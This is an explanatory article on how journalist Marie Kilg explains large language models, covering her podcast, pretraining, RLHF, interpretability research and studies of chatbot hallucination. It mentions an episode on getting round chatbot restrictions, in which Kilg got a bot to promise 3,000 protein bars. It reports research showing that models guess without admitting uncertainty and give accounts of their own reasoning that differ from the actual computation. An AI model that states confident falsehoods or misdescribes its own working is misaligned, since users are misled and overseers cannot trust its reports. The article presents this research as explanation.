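# How Marie Kilg explains large language models on Der KI-Podcast and elsewhere

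## Marie Kilg, the podcast and the record of what she has said

Marie Kilg is a German journalist, product manager and consultant who explains artificial intelligence (AI) to a general audience. She is one of three hosts of *Der KI-Podcast* ("The AI Podcast"), a weekly programme from German public broadcasting. Much of what she explains there and elsewhere is about large language models, which companies train on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models.

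### Career

Kilg trained as a journalist and started out in traditional media. In 2017 she moved to Amazon, where she worked on the voice assistant Alexa, first as an editor and later in several other roles, according to the introduction to her interview on *Werkstatt Gespräch*, a podcast from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung). Alexa was new in Germany, and Amazon wanted people who knew the country's language and culture. Kilg was responsible in particular for the assistant's German personality, which in practice meant writing replies to small talk and insults by hand. Also in 2017, she trained her first neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a very large number of internal values, according to the Berlin literature festival (ILB) biography *Marie Kilg* (2026).

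She also developed bots for media companies and universities, including a social bot named Judith Botler. Her entry in Speakerinnen, a directory of women speakers, is titled *Marie Kilg* and lists a 2018 lecture in Munich on automation and voice technology and a 2019 panel on automated news texts. She was therefore addressing machine-written text some years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

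Several of Kilg's biographies mention a 2022 project, the column by "Anic T Wae" in the Berlin daily *taz*. Anic is a fictitious author whose texts came from a language model. According to Speakerinnen's summary of a talk in Malmö, Kilg described herself and her collaborators as Anic's parents, who wanted to give their columnist as much independence as possible but still had to set rules. The experiment was meant to find out what it would mean for an AI to write articles, and Kilg afterwards stressed how much human labour went into each step. On her Ko-fi page, she calls Anic the first non-human columnist in a German print newspaper. That is a safer claim than the broader one in Tech Show Frankfurt's *Speakers*, which describes Anic as the world's first AI-powered newspaper columnist.

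Kilg worked as an innovation manager at Deutsche Welle, Germany's international public broadcaster, and became its Chief AI Officer in the summer of 2024. The annual Berlin conference on digital society, re:publica, still introduced her as innovation manager on 27–29 May, while the podcast's episode notes, which MyPodcastData's *Der KI-Podcast* reproduces, use her new title from 20 August. She went on to set up the broadcaster's central AI team and lead work on its AI strategy.

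She appears to have left that post since. Tech Show Frankfurt billed her as an "AI Advisor" in May 2026 and described her time as Chief AI Officer in the past tense. ILB also used the past tense for a panel that September. Her Speakerinnen profile still describes her as "currently" at Deutsche Welle, but it also lists her Frankfurt talk, so most likely somebody added the talk without updating the older text. Neither conference page gives a date for her departure.

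Alongside these jobs, Kilg has written "Natürlich intelligent" ("Naturally intelligent"), a fortnightly AI newsletter for Zeit Online, and *Anna & Eve*, a play for the Neuköllner Oper in Berlin. Her speaker biography for Tech Show Frankfurt lists her as Journalist of the Year for 2023, and the one for re:publica, *Marie Kilg*, lists her as Journalist of the Year for both 2023 and 2024. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves.

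### The podcast

*Der KI-Podcast* is a programme of ARD, the association of Germany's regional public broadcasters. BR24, the news brand of Bayerischer Rundfunk in Bavaria, makes it with SWR, the broadcaster in the south-west. New episodes come out on Tuesdays. The three regular hosts are Kilg, Gregor Schmalzried and Fritz Espenlaub, and ILB still listed all three in 2026. Schmalzried, a freelance technology journalist, also leads the team, according to Accelerate Tomorrow's *Gregor Schmalzried*. Espenlaub is a freelance journalist and a presenter at Bayerischer Rundfunk.

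Der KI-Podcast is for people who use AI tools and want to understand them. Its hosts promise to take on the large and small questions of the AI revolution and to separate the facts from the hype. Topics in 2024 ranged from self-driving taxis to ways to get around a chatbot's restrictions. Most episodes last 30 to 40 minutes and usually feature two people. Nearly all end with the hosts telling each other what they did with AI that week.

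By the summer of 2025 the programme had passed a hundred episodes. In the last week of July it ranked between third and sixth in Apple's German science chart and eighth or ninth in Spotify's. Tech Show Frankfurt and ILB both call it Germany's most successful AI podcast. The charts make that plausible but don't prove it, because they rank the show against science podcasts in general and don't give audience figures.

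Listeners who rate the podcast mostly like it. Rephonic's *Der KI-Podcast*, a directory entry from around September 2025, shows an average of 4.8 out of 5 from about 2,600 ratings. Three of the five reviews it displays praise the programme, and one of these calls it informative, unexcited and entertaining. The other two give it one star. One complains about a spoiler for the film *F1*. The other finds the show rather shallow and compares two of the hosts to fans talking about their hero, as if OpenAI were the sponsor. That complaint bears on the podcast's promise to separate facts from hype, but one anonymous review is thin evidence of bias. People who rate a podcast are mostly people who chose to keep listening to it. Their ratings show that the explanations please the audience, but don't measure whether the explanations are correct.

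### Who said what

The podcast has three hosts who work in changing pairs, so it is easy to credit Kilg with a colleague's explanation. For example, Schmalzried and Espenlaub hosted the episode of 28 May 2024, "Wie funktioniert KI eigentlich?" ("How does AI actually work?"), which explains language models by going through the letters of "GPT" one at a time. Kilg's name appears only in the list of nine people under "editing and collaboration".

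That staff list is weak evidence that she contributed to the script. MyPodcastData reproduces the notes to ten episodes from the spring and summer of 2024, and Kilg is on the staff list for all ten, though she appeared on air in only five.

| Date in 2024 | Episode (title in English) | On air |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | How is AI advancing research? | Schmalzried, Espenlaub |
| 7 May | How do I crack the AI? | Kilg, Espenlaub |
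| 14 May | AI alignment: could an AI kill us all? | Schmalzried, Kilg |
| 21 May | How "woke" should AI be? | Schmalzried, Kilg |
| 28 May | How does AI actually work? | Schmalzried, Espenlaub |
| 4 June | Should we ban artificial humans? | Espenlaub, Christian Schiffer |
| 11 June | Apple and the smartphone of the future | Schmalzried, guest Philipp Klöckner |
| 18 June | Will an AI win our Euros prediction game? | Espenlaub, Schmalzried |
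| 20 August | Is AI choking on its own data? | Schmalzried, Kilg |
| 27 August | Is the self-driving car finally here? | Schmalzried, Kilg |

The notes to the 7 May episode don't list the hosts, so the pairing in the table comes from the chapter titles. One title refers to how "Marie" got a chatbot to promise her 3,000 protein bars, which is about as close as episode notes come to recording something Kilg did.

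The notes for the episodes she hosted list the topic, the chapters in order and the reading behind them. On 20 August, for example, she and Schmalzried spent about six minutes on "model collapse", the loss of quality and variety when developers repeatedly train models on text from earlier models, and they linked to the paper on it in *Nature*. Kilg therefore took part in a discussion of that research, but the notes don't show which of the two explained it, in what words or with what reservations.

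Kilg's fullest interview on record is with the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, which published a ten-page transcript. The transcript is undated, but its contents suggest that the interview took place in the second half of 2023. The presenters describe GPT-4 as the paid version of ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 as the free one, so they were speaking after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They also play a clip from "this year's" re:publica. This can hardly be the conference of late May 2024, because OpenAI had begun offering a newer model, GPT-4o, to free users two weeks earlier, which leaves the conference of June 2023. Kilg was therefore describing the chatbots of 2023, so some of her remarks about what they can do are now out of date.

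Some ideas in the transcript come from speakers other than Kilg. The two interviewers, Nina Heinrich and Philine Janus, often offer a summary or comparison of their own, and Kilg answers "genau" ("exactly"). For example, when Kilg talks about using bots to get her thoughts moving, Heinrich supplies the term "sparring partner". Kilg's agreement here was probably more than politeness, because an earlier interview, *KI becomes kind of a virtual sparring partner* (Priller-Gebhardt, 2023), already has the phrase as a quotation in its headline. Most such cases have no second source, so the idea is the interviewer's, with Kilg's assent. The speaker in the re:publica clip is the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, and the account of why ChatGPT makes mistakes is hers alone. Heinrich's closing summary also adds that people learn by sight and touch, a contrast that Kilg had not drawn in those terms.

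Interviews with Kilg's colleagues need the same care. In *AI in newsrooms*, Kronenbürger interviews the podcast's host Schmalzried for the Goethe-Institut, and Schmalzried's opinions about AI in journalism are not evidence of Kilg's.

### The toolbox

Kilg's most careful definitions are in a written briefing on AI for people who work in the media, with Theresa Körner as second author. They apparently wrote it in early 2024, since they present examples of what is already possible that year. The text doesn't show who wrote which parts, so the definitions belong to both.

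They begin by defining AI as the part of computer science that tries, in the broadest sense, to teach machines "human-like" (their quotation marks) abilities or characteristics. They add that the term dates from the 1950s, covers very different disciplines and has no single agreed definition. They compare AI to a toolbox containing many methods. One of these is machine learning, which uses mathematical procedures to get machines to derive rules from large data sets by themselves.

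For a newcomer in 2024 this was a useful correction, because public discussion of AI was almost entirely about ChatGPT. It also covers the systems that newsrooms had already been using to translate and recommend articles. The image works less well for the next terms on the list, because a reader could take generative AI for a separate tool alongside machine learning. The briefing uses "generative AI" for systems that produce new content such as text or pictures, and Kilg and Körner contrast it with other areas like classification, image recognition and robotics. Machine learning is a way for a system to get its rules, whatever it produces, and today's generative systems are built with it, as are most image recognition systems.

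A system can also produce text without being generative in their sense. Since about 2010, they explain, news organisations have published automated texts, at first on earthquakes, sport and local news in the United States and later on the stock market, the weather and election results. A person writes a text with gaps, and a program fills them from a table of figures. The method needs standardised data and suits routine reports. A generative system has no such template. It learns regularities of language or images from a large amount of training data supplied by its developers. Kilg's hand-written replies for Alexa belong with the older kind of system, while the chatbots she now explains are generative.

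Kilg and Körner acknowledge that companies do not always disclose which sources their models learn from, though these include social media, forums and Wikipedia. The rules a model arrives at also often remain unclear. But a single system can do a wide range of jobs, while a template does only one.

Large language models are the branch of generative AI that deals with text. The briefing defines one as an AI model that analyses large amounts of text and uses them to generate human-like text. This is correct, but it leaves out that the model generates text by predicting what comes next, which Kilg does describe in her interview. "GPT" stands for "generative pretrained transformer", which the briefing explains only briefly. It translates "pretrained" into German and calls a transformer "a particular AI architecture". Kilg and Körner also make a small slip when they write that ChatGPT and GPT-4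 are both based on large language models. GPT-4 is itself such a model, while ChatGPT is the chatbot people type their questions into, and OpenAI has replaced the model inside it several times.

The last term on their list is "large multimodal model", which handles images, video and sound as well as text. They expected it to be the next generation. These models now exist, but most people still call the systems behind the leading chatbots "language models", even those that can process photographs.

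## Explaining how a chatbot learns and produces text

Kilg explains next-word prediction in her interview with the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, when one of the hosts asks her what machine learning is. She says people have to give the machine very large amounts of text, to which it then applies mathematics, or "super fancy Statistik" ("super fancy statistics"). For ChatGPT and the system behind her columnist Anic T Wae, this meant billions of pages from the whole internet and anything else the companies could find. The computer goes through the text character by character and picks up regularities, such as that a space comes every few characters and is usually followed by a letter.

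Kilg describes training as a guessing game. The computer guesses the next word and then checks which word comes next. If the guess was right, it makes a note of that, and if not, it guesses again. It repeats this until it predicts the next word very well. When Kilg says that the computer "reads" the text, she interrupts herself to warn that it doesn't read as a person does.

### Predicting the next word

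Kilg mentions in passing that the computer can check its own guesses against the text. This made these models possible, because nobody has to mark the guesses and developers can train on far more text than people could label. Developers call this first and largest stage pretraining.

Her version simplifies training in two ways. A model gives every possible next word a probability, and training depends on how high that probability was for the word in the text, not on whether a single guess was right or wrong. The model also doesn't keep guessing at the same gap until it succeeds.

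In an invented example, not one of Kilg's, a model receives the words "Die Hauptstadt von Bayern ist" ("The capital of Bavaria is"). It gives "München" a probability of 0.90, "Nürnberg" 0.04, and all the other words it could produce a combined 0.06. The program could then take the most probable word. More often it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in a hundred attempts it would write "München" about ninety times and "Nürnberg" about four.

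A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of word. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, "München" is 22.5 times as likely as "Nürnberg". At 0.5 it is about 506 times as likely, and at 2 it is less than five times as likely. The program adds the chosen word to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for what follows "München". A 300-word answer takseveral hundred such rounds.

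In training, the developers already have the next word, so they can calculate a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the text continues with "München", the penalty is 0.11. If it continues with "Nürnberg", the penalty is 3.22. An algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing each of the model's internal values (its parameters) would raise or lower the penalty, and shifts them all a little in the direction that lowers it. Hildebrandt (2023), in *Wie funktioniert ChatGPT?*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Mainz, put the number of parameters at about 175 billion. Training then moves on to other text.

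Because the penalty is logarithmic, overconfidence raises the average. If 90 out of 100 such passages continue with "München", the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "München" a probability of exactly 0.90. Counting all other words together, that average is about 0.33. A model that gave "München" 0.99 would average about 0.47, because each of the ten exceptions would carry a penalty of 4.61. Pretraining therefore teaches a model how often a word follows in the training data. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the resulting sentence is true, which is one cause of hallucination, a chatbot's tendency to present false or invented statements as fact.

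Kilg's "character by character" is wrong for the chatbots she is describing. They work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or special characters. Tokens are important enough in practice that MUC.DAI's *ChatGPT* (2023), another university slide deck, spends six slides on TikToken, OpenAI's program for splitting text into tokens. A common word is often a single token, while a long German compound takes several. "München" might be two, in which case the model would predict the first piece and then the second. In many of these systems a space belongs to the token that follows it, so the model hardly has to learn the rule about spaces and letters that Kilg gives as her example. The model receives a number for each token, not the letters inside it, which helps explain why chatbots of that period could write a decent essay and still miscount the letters in a word.

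In the episode of 28 May 2024 on the letters in GPT, Schmalzried and Espenlaub spent about four and a half minutes on "generative" (how a model arrives at its next word), more than ten on "pretrained" (training), and about six and a half on "transformer" (the inside of the model), according to the notes in MyPodcastData. Kilg's interview covers the first two topics but not the third.

A transformer consists mainly of attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and the layers between them, which process the information at each position. In the Bavarian example, the model makes its prediction at the word "ist", which on its own could precede almost anything. Attention layers bring in relevant information from "Hauptstadt" and "Bayern". The transformer is a large part of why a chatbot can stay on one subject for a page, unlike the next-word suggestions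 above a phone's keyboard.

### Training data and the people who label it

"The whole internet" is an exaggeration. Hildebrandt puts the training text at about 45 terabytes, while MUC.DAI gives about 570 gigabytes for GPT-3. OpenAI collected the larger amount from the web and kept only the smaller one after filtering. That was still around 400 billion tokens, or a billion pages at 400 tokens a page, so Kilg's "billions of pages" is about right for the period. Developers have since moved to trillions of tokens. Outsiders can seldom check what is in them, so Kilg and Körner's warning about undisclosed sources applies to most of the leading chatbots today.

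Kilg stresses in the interview how much human work goes into AI. People have to sort pictures and mark which ones show a cat. For a system that detects the mood of online comments, they first have to label a few hundred or a few thousand comments as positive, negative or neutral. She says much of this work happens in countries with lower wages, naming Kenya and India, where people spend many hours sorting images or telling the machine "right" or "wrong".

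This is useful for an audience that sees only the finished chatbot, but the interview conflates two kinds of training. The image classifiers she describes need labels from the start, whereas a language model is pretrained without them, and people are paid afterwards to write sample answers, compare the model's answers or mark harmful text. Kenya is still a good example, because OpenAI had workers there label descriptions of violence and abuse for a safety filter. Developers now also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and judge answers, so the work is no longer all low-paid clickwork.

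Her best-known comparison also comes from image recognition. She says a computer needs millions of pictures of cats before it can reliably recognise one, while a child may need only a single cat, because children have a much better grasp of concepts. In a box in the programme, the hosts inaccurately add that Google showed a neural network ten million cat pictures in 2012. Google's researchers used ten million unlabelled stills from YouTube videos, and most of the stills showed no cat.

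The comparison also holds for language. By their early teens, children have met perhaps 100 million words, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3 was trained on. But the comparison depends on whether one counts earlier learning. After pretraining, a language model can often pick up a new task from one or a few examples in the user's question, which MUC.DAI's slides list as "one-shot" and "few-shot" use. The child who recognises cats after meeting one also has earlier learning to draw on, and Kilg points out that the child sees the animal from several sides.

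Models also pick up prejudice from their data. Kilg and Schmalzried discussed "how clichés get into AI" for about nine minutes in the episode "Wie 'woke' sollte KI sein?" ("How 'woke' should AI be?") of 21 May 2024. The episode notes don't include their explanation, but they list its sources, including reports on stereotyped AI images and on attempts to generate pictures of Black African doctors treating white children. One link is jokingly labelled "AI concludes: rulers cause cancer". Doctors often photograph suspicious skin marks next to a ruler, so a system trained on such photographs can learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer.

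In the interview's recorded clip, Katharina Zweig applies this to language models. She says that most of the texts are in English and that the older ones are mainly about male presidents and female secretaries. A model picks up this imbalance because of the penalty described above: if nine in ten passages about a secretary continue with "she", the model does best by giving "she" a probability of 0.90. The program can then make the imbalance worse when it picks words. If it always takes the most probable word, it writes "she" every time, and even at a temperature of 0.5 the share rises to almost 99 per cent.

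The episode's next chapter, about five minutes long, covers how AI acquires political leanings and points to another cause, the developers' own choices. Its sources include OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how the company wants its models to behave, and the dispute over Google's Gemini. In early 2024, Google's developers had tried to counter stereotypes in the data by making Gemini's pictures of people more diverse. They overcorrected, and the system produced historically absurd pictures, such as Black soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War.

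### Human feedback and the contrast with Alexa

A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor chatbot. If someone asks it for the capital of Bavaria, it may well continue with more quiz questions, since lists of them are common on the web. CHAI, a group for humanities-centred AI at the University of Hamburg, calls the original GPT-3 "misaligned" in its lecture slides, because what developers train a model to do can differ from what people want from it.

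Kilg explains the remedy as a second layer on top of the system that predicts what one could say next. She calls it "so eine Schicht Mensch" ("a kind of layer of human"). People chat with the bot and give each answer a thumbs up or a thumbs down, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). She says this is why ChatGPT is good at avoiding racist and dangerous statements, and why it tends to reply that it is only a chatbot and has no opinion.

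This is a good account for a listener with no technical background, but it leaves out a second model. In the usual method, people see two or more answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a separate scoring model, called a reward model. If it gives one answer a score of 2 and another a score of 1, the standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻¹), gives a 0.73 chance that a person would prefer the first. The penalty is again a negative logarithm: 0.31 if the person did prefer the first answer and 1.31 if not. The scoring model can then rate far more answers than people could read, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract points when the chatbot's model drifts too far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it can produce odd text that scores well but that nobody would like.

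RLHF changes the parameters of the model itself, so the word "layer" could also mislead by suggesting a filter that catches bad sentences on their way out. Some companies do run such filters as well. After RLHF, there is still only one network producing the probabilities, though it may give "München" a different probability than before. The raters' taste influences the model, as does their judgement about safety. MUC.DAI's slides repeat OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT is often too wordy and overuses certain phrases, which OpenAI attributed partly to raters who preferred longer answers.

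Since Kilg gave the interview, developers have added another kind of training that matters at least as much. From 2024 on, beginning with OpenAI's o1, they have used reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or software that has to pass a test. The model makes many attempts at the same problem and writes out its working each time. If four out of sixteen attempts reach the right result, training makes the steps in those four more likely. Much of chatbots' improvement in mathematics and programming since then comes from this method. Kilg's "guess, check and guess again" describes it better than it describes pretraining. Her description of ChatGPT as a system that tries to predict a plausible answer fits less well, because this training rewards only correct results. The method is less useful for tasks such as writing a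 letter of condolence, which no program can mark as right or wrong.

Kilg explains what is new about ChatGPT by comparing it with Alexa, which she used to work on. If someone asked Alexa for the chancellor's birthday, it looked up the date in a database that another team at Amazon had connected. No database has a good reply to "How was your day?", so she and her colleagues wrote one. She says they were "cautious and conservative" and wanted to know exactly what Alexa would answer, because they didn't want to risk a racist or insulting reply. With ChatGPT, nobody has anticipated the question and written an answer, so its replies are unpredictable.

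This is one of her most useful explanations, because she can describe both sides from experience. But a chatbot's replies are "unpredictable" for two reasons. One is the random draw, which developers can switch off by always taking the most probable word. Even without it, nobody wrote the answers in advance and nobody can foresee every question, so the only way to find out what the chatbot will reply is to try it. RLHF makes unwanted answers rarer, but it can't guarantee what the chatbot will say, as Amazon could with hand-written replies. The contrast applies to the older Alexa. In 2025 Amazon began to release Alexa+, a version of the assistant rebuilt on large language models.

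### What the network has learned

Kilg tells the hosts that one can describe training with complete mathematical precision. This is true of the procedure, because every step, from calculating the probabilities to adjusting the parameters, is arithmetic that a programmer can write down. But the result is billions of numbers, and the arithmetic doesn't explain what they do together. Kilg and Körner include a caveat about unclear rules in their briefing, but it is missing from the interview.

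Researchers have since uncovered some of those rules. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, where they work. They built a substitute network from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features led to a given answer. Then they strengthened or suppressed the same features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as expected.

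One of their tests resembles the Bavarian example. They gave the model a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly continued with "Austin". Features for Texas became active and combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered "Sacramento". The model also associated Dallas directly with Austin, so it was only partly reasoning in two steps. "Predicting the next word" is an accurate name for the task, but it doesn't describe how a model carries it out.

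The same research qualifies the claim in the notes to the May 2024 episode that language models basically only ever complete the next word. Lindsey and colleagues had the model continue a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot. Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the words leading up to the end of the line changed too. In 25 other poems they inserted a different word as the planned ending, and the model finished on that word in 70 per cent of cases. It still produced one token at a time, but its choice of early tokens depended on the planned ending. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

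The model used two routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum at roughly 92 and the other worked out that it must end in 5, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the one. A chatbot's explanation of its own working is text it has learned to produce, and may have little to do with the actual calculation.

Kilg also explains that sentiment analysis is a separate branch of AI, and that ChatGPT doesn't necessarily analyse a user's feelings just because other machines can. That distinction looks less firm after this work, because Lindsey and colleagues list sentiments among the concepts that features can represent, without a separate program having to run. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to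 turn a second model's internal activity into a written description, and a third to reconstruct the activity from that description. Some descriptions included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward a faithful description, so the researchers checked their main cases by other methods.

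This is still far from a full explanation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has since moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text reveals less. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reports that Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier.

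Cammarata is less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that they can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. His clearest result is that after ordinary improvements to the design of an older image-recognition network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, where earlier researchers had found almost none. He offers the wider claim as a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how billions of them together arrive at 0.90 for "München".

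## Explaining why chatbots state falsehoods and how to check them

In her interview with the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, Kilg calls ChatGPT a "Textvorhersagesystem" ("text prediction system") that tries to predict a plausible answer. She doesn't discuss accuracy there, but her description explains most of why chatbots hallucinate, since a plausible answer can be false.

### Plausible and true

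For the capital of Bavaria, the plausible answer is also the true one, because many texts name Munich. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a village mayor who appears in only one short article online. The model has learned from millions of biographies that a date follows "was born on". If it has retained nothing about this mayor, its best prediction gives each day of the year a probability of about 0.003, and the program still picks one. The user gets a well-formed sentence with a precise date that is almost certainly wrong. "I don't know" is an unlikely continuation because it rarely appears in biographies.

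The same process produces the right answer about Munich and the wrong one about the mayor, so readers can't judge whether an answer is true by its tone. In the interview's recorded clip, Katharina Zweig likewise says that ChatGPT states complete nonsense with full conviction. One of the presenters, Philine Janus, recommends fact-checking because the free version's knowledge ended in 2021. That was a good reason at the time, but even a newly trained model could invent facts such as the mayor's birthday.

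*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, turns this into a mathematical argument. A model that produces statements can also be used to judge them, by accepting those to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that rarely produced falsehoods would therefore also be a good judge. The paper proves that, apart from some correction terms, a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least twice its rate of misjudgements. No pattern separates true birthdays from false ones, so even the best judge gets many of them wrong, and a model that answers anyway must also get many wrong.

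The researchers also estimated how often models get such facts wrong. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once is a good guide to the share not yet seen at all. When the researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

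### Why guessing pays

Hallucination is avoidable, because a chatbot could say "I don't know" whenever it gives no answer a high probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have trained and selected models to guess instead. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Only one of the ten widely used tests they examined gave any credit for admitting ignorance.

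If the examiners deduct a point for each error, the same guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and guessing improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. A deduction of three points raises that threshold to 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues propose that test-makers state the deduction in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses.

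OpenAI published its own example with the paper. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and almost never declined. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. The older model ranks slightly higher if only correct answers count, but if each error loses a point, the older model scores −51 out of 100 and the newer one −4.

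Kilg's phrase covers the first half of this account, in which a model learns what text looks like, but not the second, in which developers reward answers over expressions of uncertainty. The remedy works only if the model can estimate fairly well how likely it is to be right. The theory mainly covers questions that a model answers from its training. Most chatbots now search the web first and write their answer from the pages they find, which helps in the mayor example but introduces new sources of error.

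### Kilg's comparison with Google

In April 2023, Priller-Gebhardt told Kilg that AI software cannot distinguish fact from fiction and asked what risks this entails. Kilg replied that AI is no more dangerous than a Google search or research on Wikipedia, as long as people follow journalistic standards. She said the only risk comes when people use the technology without understanding what it is and where its limits are. She then added a second risk, that people may deliberately use it to produce fake news.

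Kilg's comparison of ChatGPT with Google holds mainly for journalists who confirm every statement elsewhere, since they will catch a false one wherever it came from. For everyone else, it was too favorable to the ChatGPT of early 2023, because Google returned a list of pages, each with a publisher and often a date, while ChatGPT normally returned a single text with no links.

By 2025 the leading chatbots cited sources, and public broadcasters tested how well they did so. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 organisations from the EBU and partners such as America's NPR put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The organisations worked in 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context,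 the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot had added opinions of its own. DW, the news service of Deutsche Welle, reported that the journalists did not know which assistant had produced each answer.

They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers. The accompanying EBU and BBC toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. Including smaller problems, 81 per cent of the answers had an issue. Sourcing problems were the most common. In 31 per cent of the answers, the cited page didn't support the claim, or the chatbot gave no source or one that nobody could verify. Accuracy problems affected 20 per cent and missing context 14 per cent.

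| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises the total considerably, while the other three average about 34 per cent. The four hardly differed on accuracy alone, at 18 to 22 per cent.

Many of the errors were not inventions. When asked who the Pope was, Copilot gave the familiar answer, Francis, even though it added that he had died on 21 April. The chatbots did worst on changing stories, such as the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar, and best on settled facts, such as the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. They also made up or altered quotations. Of the 1,053 answers with a direct quotation, 12 per cent had a significant problem with it.

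The three German participants were ARD, ZDF and Deutsche Welle (DW), where Kilg had become Chief AI Officer the year before. DW's journalists found notable flaws in 53 per cent of the answers they rated and accuracy problems in 29 per cent, according to the broadcaster's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In one answer, ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office.

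The broadcasters have a stake in the results. Chatbots use their reporting and may keep readers away from their websites, and Deutsche Welle's director general used the results to call for regulation and a share of the revenue. Their questions also began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible", which most users wouldn't add and which gave the chatbots an extra chance to fail on sourcing. But the examples, such as the one about a chancellor who has left office, are specific and factual enough to check.

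The BBC had run a smaller test with answers from December 2024. In the BBC's own ratings from the two tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months. The improvement may have been larger, because the first test used paid versions of three of the four assistants. The EBU (2025) then looked for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures in July 2026.

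The results also fit the argument about guessing. The chatbots declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in the BBC's first test. The EBU and BBC cite a similar finding from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The chatbots NewsGuard tests declined 31 per cent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later.

The evidence so far doesn't show whether a chatbot is more dangerous than Google, because it doesn't include search results rated by the same criteria. NPR compared chatbots with search engines in the summer of 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots were better than search engines at not spreading falsehoods uncritically. The detailed figures here come from *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which an AI drafted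 and Abu-Fadel edited. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7 per cent), and four search engines failed to do so in 18 of 120 searches (15 per cent).

A search failed if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, whereas a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story, so the two kinds of failure are not quite the same. Google also objected that people rarely ask such questions. Still, the chatbots did better than the searches on this kind of question, and Kilg's comparison has held up better than there was reason to expect in 2023. The summaries that search engines now place above their links did worse than the links, though Google's summaries got most questions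 right.

Kilg's other point, about people who don't understand what they are using, has more support. In a BBC survey published with the broadcasters' study, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. But even someone who knows exactly how a chatbot works can't tell from the text that Scholz has left office.

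### Error rates in 2026

Hallucination rates from 2026 differ mainly because researchers count different things. Abu-Fadel cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. About 11 per cent of their factual claims had no support in the pages cited next to them, though an unsupported claim can still be true. This figure is not directly comparable with the broadcasters' 31 per cent, because it is a share of claims and theirs is a share of answers. If every answer contained ten claims, each with an independent 11 per cent chance of being unsupported, about 69 per cent of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim.

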